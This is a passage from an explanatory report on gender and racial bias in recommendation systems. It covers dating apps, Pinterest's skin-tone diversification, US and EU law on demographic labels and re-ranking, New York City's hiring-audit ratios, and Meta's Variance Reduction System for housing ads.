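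Dawoon Kang, a co-founder, told BuzzFeed News that until the app had enough information about a user, it used data on other users to maximize the chance of a connection. The app therefore combined this default with the stated preferences of the people it recommended. The user had expected "no preference" to bring variety, which is a different goal from matching people by ethnicity or ignoring ethnicity.

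Other people's filters can greatly change whom members of a small group are matched with. Suppose an app has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, including 20 Arab men and 20 Arab women, and pairs everyone once a day. The Arab women have no preference, but ten of the Arab men will accept only Arab women. If the app satisfies those men every day, about half of the Arab women will be paired with an Arab man on any given day, compared with an average of 2% under random pairing.

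The company confirmed the rule, so the report is good evidence of how the app worked. It does not show how common the pattern was, because it relies on the experiences of a few users and does not count the suggestions they received. Some of those experiences also do not fit a simple same-ethnicity matching rule. White women with no preference said they saw mostly Asian men, although at one point 55% of the app's users were white and 29% were Asian. A paired-profile test could have separated the explanations by changing only the user's stated ethnicity, then changing "no preference" to a selection of every ethnicity.

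An app can also disadvantage a racial group without any data on race. In 2023, the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its algorithm, after users complained of too little ethnic diversity among the people they saw. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) explains that the algorithm used profile texts and past likes but had no access to photographs or ethnicity. It favored pairs who were likely to like each other.

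Requiring a mutual like can magnify a modest preference for one's own group. Suppose 90% of users are white, and everyone likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of those from the other group. The chance of a mutual like is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% for two people from the same group and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% for a mixed pair. Averaged over all possible partners, it is 8.5% for a white user and 4.5% for a non-white user. An algorithm that shows the likeliest pairs first would therefore tend to give non-white users less exposure.

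The institute concluded that Breeze's algorithm indirectly discriminated against non-white users and that the company had to prevent this. However, the institute relied on Breeze's own assumptions about users' preferences and did not measure how often the app showed anyone's profile. Measuring this would also require deciding which users to compare. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group whose members usually find a partner after one date and leave the app. The app would show their profiles less often, but they would not be worse off. Comparing equally active users would avoid counting this difference as harm.

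They also discuss making every recommendation mutual, a remedy that needs no ethnicity data. If the app shows one person to another, it must also show the second person to the first, so someone who sees ten profiles appears to only ten people. This limits the exposure of the most popular users but does not guarantee that the app will find suitable matches for the least popular ones.

Most later evidence about race on dating apps is weaker than an audit. In 2024, Rolling Out reported that Black women on TikTok claimed their Hinge profiles became more visible when they changed their stated race to white. Any edit to a profile might raise its visibility, so a test would need a comparison group that made some other change. Apryl Williams, who wrote a book on race and online dating, told the Mozilla Foundation that many users of color suspect apps of showing them only to certain people, but that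 outsiders cannot see the code. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations* (Kalra, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the live app in India, but it studied gender rather than race.

Researchers can also look at whom people marry. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026) combines US survey data on marriages with estimates of each app's popularity by state and year, based on internet searches. It suggests that Tinder's size could have opposite effects, because a large app makes it easier to find a preferred type of partner but may also show people profiles from more varied backgrounds. Researchers cannot use marriage data alone to separate the effect of an app's recommendations from that of its filters or its mix of users.

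A high rate of same-race relationships is not necessarily a fault that an app should correct. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) simulates changes to a dating site that might reduce that rate, but states that such relationships are not a social ill in themselves. The case is stronger for changing a default that users did not choose and do not know about.

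### Diversifying results by skin tone at Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people save images for inspiration, has changed its live recommendations to show a wider range of skin tones. It presents the change as a response to users who wanted to feel represented, whereas Meta changed its delivery of housing ads under a legal settlement, covered in the next section. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes Pinterest's system and its tests. The system applies mainly to fashion and beauty, where images often show people.

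A computer vision model sorts the skin tones visible in images into ranges. The company does not predict users' own skin tone or ethnicity, so the system aims for variety within the list and not demographic match. The main measure is

Div@k = searches or requests with every skin-tone range in the top k / all searches or requests

Images that show no skin do not count toward the k places. The measure has no benchmark for each range's share, so if there were four ranges, a list of ten images with seven in one range and one in each of the others would score the same as a nearly even list.

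The first version took images from each range in turn. Pinterest tested it by randomly assigning users to the old or the new results.

| Part of the site | Test period | Increase in Div@k | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Five weeks, 2020 | 250% | Positive |
| Related products | Ten weeks, 2020 | 270% | Neutral |
| Home page for new users | Four weeks, 2021 | 650% | Neutral |

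Silva and colleagues report only relative changes, but these are enough to calculate upper limits on the starting values. Div@k cannot exceed 100%, and it rose by 650%, or a factor of 7.5, on new users' home pages, so at most 13% of those pages could have included every range before the change. The same calculation gives limits of 29% for search and 27% for related products.

Taking turns ignores how much more relevant one image may be than another, so Pinterest switched to a method that weighs each image's predicted usefulness against its similarity to the others in the list. For related products, this slightly reduced Div@k compared with taking turns, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5%, and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%.

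The company also changed retrieval. For search, reserving places for underrepresented ranges raised Div@k by a further 14%. For related products, a similar change raised Div@k by 8% in the retrieved set but by only about 1% in the final list, so most of the gain was lost during ranking.

These were large randomized experiments, with a few million users per group for search and related products, so they are strong evidence that Pinterest could show more varied skin tones without reducing overall engagement. They do not show whether users with darker skin benefited most, because Pinterest did not record users' skin tone. The company could study this by surveying a sample of users who volunteer that information, without inferring it for everyone. The results may not carry over to apps that recommend people to contact, where the people in the images would have to respond to the extra attention.

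## What the law allows when collecting labels and changing recommendations

A platform that wants to respond to an audit has to consider three steps separately: collecting or inferring people's gender and race, using those labels to measure a system, and using them to choose whom to recommend. In the United States, most of the legal risk comes from the third step. The European Union restricts data on race as soon as a company collects or infers it.

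| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or inferring labels | Generally lawful, though questions to job applicants can become evidence of discrimination | Race: prohibited unless an exception applies. Gender: ordinary personal data |
| Measuring a system | Lawful, and sometimes mandatory under state or city law | Race: allowed for detecting bias, under strict conditions |
| Choosing whom to recommend | Risky in employment, especially by race | Depends on equality law, which allows some positive action |

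### Collecting labels in the United States

No general federal law stops a US company from recording or inferring gender and race for an audit. Some states have stricter privacy laws, and LinkedIn leaves their residents out of its race estimates.

Employers have to be careful about when they ask people for their race or gender. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025) notes the EEOC's view that asking candidates about protected traits can suggest that the answers influenced the selection. An employer can reduce this risk by keeping the answers away from recruiters and out of the ranking model.

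The federal government also collects labels, but may soon stop. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report how many women, men and members of each racial group they employ in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending these reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that making employers sort workers by race and sex, without any allegation of discrimination, conflicts with Title VII's requirement that employment practices be colorblind. The vote was two to one, and critics think the agency would lose an essential tool for finding patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

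Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advises employers that they must still file the reports unless a final rule ends the requirement. Without the reports, auditors would lose one source of workforce benchmarks but could still use census surveys.

Some states have their own reporting requirements. Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* explains that Illinois employers with at least 100 workers must submit demographic and pay data to obtain an equal pay certificate. Massachusetts requires copies of the federal reports and uses the federal filing rules to define which employers must submit them, so its requirement may not survive if those rules are repealed.

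### Measuring gaps while federal enforcement retreats

Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high school education and a passing score on an intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

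A disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), makes each step of a claim harder for workers. They must prove that the specific practice, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. The opinion presumes that selection methods such as aptitude tests are job-related, and employers need only a rational business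 purpose. Any alternative that workers propose must work just as well for the employer, including on cost.

Under the first of these changes, if women made up 50% of qualified engineers but 28% of the top 25 in a candidate search, a worker would need to show how much of that gap came from a particular filter or ranking model, not just that the gap exists. One way to do this would be to measure the drop in women's share at retrieval separately from the drop at ranking.

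Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Private and state-law claims remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistical gaps as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, so measuring them is still useful under its reading.

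Some states, by contrast, have tightened their rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Under California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A company that hires in these states therefore has a legal reason to measure bias even if federal enforcement is weak.

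### New York City's bias ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit within the year before an employer uses an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. For tools that select people, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

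If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.80. The auditor reports ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These ratios compare the tool's results for different groups of candidates and do not use the recruiter's identity, so they are closer to group representation than to demographic match.

The ratios leave out people of unknown race or sex, but the published summary must state how many there were. Suppose the tool selects 120 of 400 men, 72 of 300 women and 36 of 300 applicants with no recorded sex. The published ratio is 0.80, but if everyone in the unknown group were a woman, the true ratio would be 0.60. Readers can tell from the count of unknown applicants that the ratio may be off, but to calculate bounds on the true ratio, they also need to know how many of those applicants the tool selected. An auditor may also leave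 out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could remove a small racial group or a combination such as Native American women.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss disparities at the top of the ranking, where they matter most. In a pool of 1,000 people, half of the women and half of the men could score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even if men held all of the top 25 places.

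The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a general sign of adverse impact, but the Office of Legal Counsel now rejects those guidelines. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the audit requirement does not cover a recruiter's search on LinkedIn for people who have not applied.

### Choosing candidates and mentors by group

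Title VII prohibits employers from classifying workers by race or sex in ways that deprive them of opportunities. It also prohibits employment agencies from classifying people or referring them for jobs on those grounds. A platform that supplies candidates might count as an employment agency, depending on how a court applied the definition.

Since 2025, the government has explicitly applied these rules to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. The EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* lists selection for interviews, "including placement on candidate slates", and exclusion from mentoring among the decisions that employers may not base on race or sex. It also warns against separating employees by group for training or other benefits, even if every group receives the same content and resources. Constangy's *7 tips for employers about DEI programs*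 quotes longer EEOC guidance that also lists access to sponsorship and workplace networks.

An employer whose mentoring software recommended only female mentors to women would probably be at risk under this guidance, because sex would determine which colleagues each employee could meet. Experimental evidence that female mentors help women would not exempt the employer. The employer could lower the risk by making every mentor available to every employee and displaying mentors' ratings, interests and availability. An optional filter for female mentors is harder to assess. The employee chooses whether to use it, but male mentors still lose a chance to take part because of their sex.

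Student mentoring comes under other laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education. A college that assigns mentors by race or gender could therefore violate these laws even if no one involved is an employee.

DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, raises a more direct legal problem in hiring, because it can put a woman ahead of a man with a higher score. Title VII prohibits changing the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. It is debatable whether a recommender's score is a "test" and whether moving someone up a search page changes its result. Re-ranking a search page is also a weaker intervention than setting a quota for interviews, since the recruiter can still contact anyone.

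Employers have lost some protection for voluntary targets. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had supported some decisions that took race or sex into account. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. But J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the agency cannot reverse *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) or *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The Supreme Court upheld a voluntary plan for race in *Weber* and one for sex in *Johnson*. Both plans addressed large imbalances in jobs from which the groups had long been absent. A permanent target applied to every search would be hard to justify under these rulings.

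US law also treats sex and race differently. An employer can occasionally require a worker of a particular sex when the job genuinely demands it, but Title VII has no such exception for race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that basing employment decisions on the racial preferences of clients or coworkers is intentional discrimination. That should concern any company that trains a candidate recommender on recruiters' clicks, because the model may learn such preferences even if no one intends it.

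### The European Union's rules on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. One category is data revealing racial or ethnic origin, which probably includes a race label inferred from a name. Sex and gender are not special categories, so a company needs a lawful reason to record a user's gender but does not need one of these exceptions. On a dating app, however, a user's gender and the gender they want to meet may together reveal their sexual orientation, which is a special category.

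The EU's AI Act originally limited its exception for detecting and correcting bias to providers of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes recruitment tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A dating app or mentoring site could now qualify. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment entered into force on July 27.

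The exception is now in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with current security methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
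- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For systems outside the high-risk class, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

These conditions affect the choice of audit. A company that wants to know whether its recommender responds to a user's stated ethnicity can often find out with artificial paired profiles, so it may struggle to justify using real people's data. It has a stronger case when measuring the racial makeup of live recommendations, because artificial profiles cannot show who actually appears in them. The ban on access by other parties could rule out sending users' names to another company's language model for labeling, and it makes giving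 race labels to an outside auditor difficult.

The deletion rule fits a periodic audit better than permanent re-ranking by race, which would need new labels for as long as it ran. Article 4a's exception also does not require users of high-risk systems, or providers and users of other systems, to look for bias. Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many of them to 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had advised lawmakers in January to keep the exception narrow.

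Whether a platform may favor a group is a separate legal question from whether it may process the data. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer an equally qualified woman where women are underrepresented, provided that a man's individual circumstances can change the outcome, but it has rejected automatic preference. An algorithm that reserves places by gender looks more like automatic preference, though a recommendation is a weaker benefit than a job. European law can also require a platform to act. For example, the Dutch human rights institute told the dating app Breeze to prevent indirect discrimination against non-white users.

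### Meta's target for housing ads

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other traits protected by the Fair Housing Act when deciding who saw housing ads. Meta settled the same month, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

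The settlement applies a group benchmark to the users who see an ad, rather than to people whom a system recommends. The benchmark is the eligible audience: users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta in the previous 30 days. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

variance = ½ Σ |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|

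Both shares count impressions (the number of times ads appear), so people who see more ads have more weight in the eligible share. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates their race with BISG, using the categories Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Suppose the eligible shares are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the delivered shares are 12%, 20%, 58% and 10%. The variance is ½ (8 + 0 + 8 + 0) = 8 points. The table shows the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit.

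| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5 points | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The ad in the example would meet the ten-point limit, even though Black users received 40% fewer impressions than the benchmark implies. Like the deviation at k, this measure can make a large proportional loss for a small group look minor.

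VRS works by changing bids. Meta holds an automatic auction each time it can show someone an ad, and gives each ad a score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user will act + ad quality

Suppose an ad has a bid of 4, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10, and it loses to a rival worth 0.11. If the ad has reached too few women, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.5 when showing the ad to a user would help correct the imbalance. The total becomes 0.14 and the ad wins. VRS can also lower bids for users in a group that has seen too much of the ad.

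The part of VRS that makes these adjustments receives the latest noisy measurement of variance and an embedding that summarizes the user. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid would reduce the gap. It does not receive explicit labels for the user's race or gender, but Meta trained it to change the racial and gender makeup of the audience.

### What the outside evaluation found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ads with and without it. They used six ads for products and services outside housing, including golf, a hair product and college courses. They turned VRS on by declaring an ad to be for housing. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They repeated the comparison for each ad three times for sex and three times for race, which produced 36 pairs.

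The variance by race was above ten points in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it the variance was below ten points in all 18 and below five in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below five points for 15 of 18 ads without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that used VRS. Because the estimate comes from those same ads, their audiences will tend to look close to it. But this does not explain why ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women reached similar racial mixes once VRS was on. The evidence that VRS reduces differences between ads is therefore stronger than the evidence that it meets the settlement's exact target.

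VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down" because the gap shrinks without the disadvantaged group gaining anything. The two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences so they wouldn't compete with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected the results for individual pairs.

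Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets, but VRS changed the audience much less in those categories. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without VRS, about 43% to 44% Black when declared as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when declared as a job or credit ad.

The settlement measures balance by impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced by gender. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined about 32,900 political ads and found that the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. Meta could in theory exempt its largest ads and still meet the 81% target for race, though the researchers did not show that it had. They also tested splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group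 at lower cost than VRS.

The official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not have found most of these problems. It recalculated compliance from totals that Meta supplied, ran no ads of its own and received no data on costs.

When the Justice Department agreed to the targets in January 2023, it announced that court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026. The department's case page lists reviewer's reports only up to December 2024, and there is no clear public record of an extension or of whether Meta still meets the targets. If oversight ends, Meta would still have duties under the Fair Housing Act, but outsiders would lose the regular reports that let them check the numbers.

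### Whether a demographic target is a remedy or discrimination

The Justice Department has taken both sides of this argument within four years. In the Meta case, it treated a demographic target as a way to remove bias that an algorithm had introduced. The algorithm had skewed the audience the advertiser chose, and the target moved the result back toward that choice. Supporters of this approach can also cite *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse practices that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group. If only intent mattered, a company could avoid responsibility for a biased model by never looking at its results.

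The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion takes the opposite position on employment. It argues that nearly every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability for gaps will be tempted to balance its hiring by group. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had violated Title VII by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The office argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of another group lose out. On that reasoning, keeping race labels out of VRS's bidding model would not make it lawful.

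The two cases involve different statutes. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but warned that racial targets in court orders could raise difficult constitutional questions. Neither side's argument applies to every recommender. The objection to balancing is strongest when the only evidence is a gap between the recommended list and a benchmark, since the gap may come from the labels, the benchmark or differences in qualifications. The objection is much weaker when a paired-profile test shows that changing a person's gender or race changes the recommendations. Both sides have reason to object to such a system because it already treats people differently by gender or race.

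The remedy matters as much as the evidence, and a platform in the United States is on firmer legal ground if it tests and redesigns a recommender before launch than if it reorders the results afterward to reach a target. Removing a feature that responds to gender, or replacing a filter that has little to do with the job, lets the system apply one rule to everyone, while re-ranking by group applies a different rule to each group and has to continue indefinitely. Under *Ricci*, employers may also consider, before they use a selection method, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.
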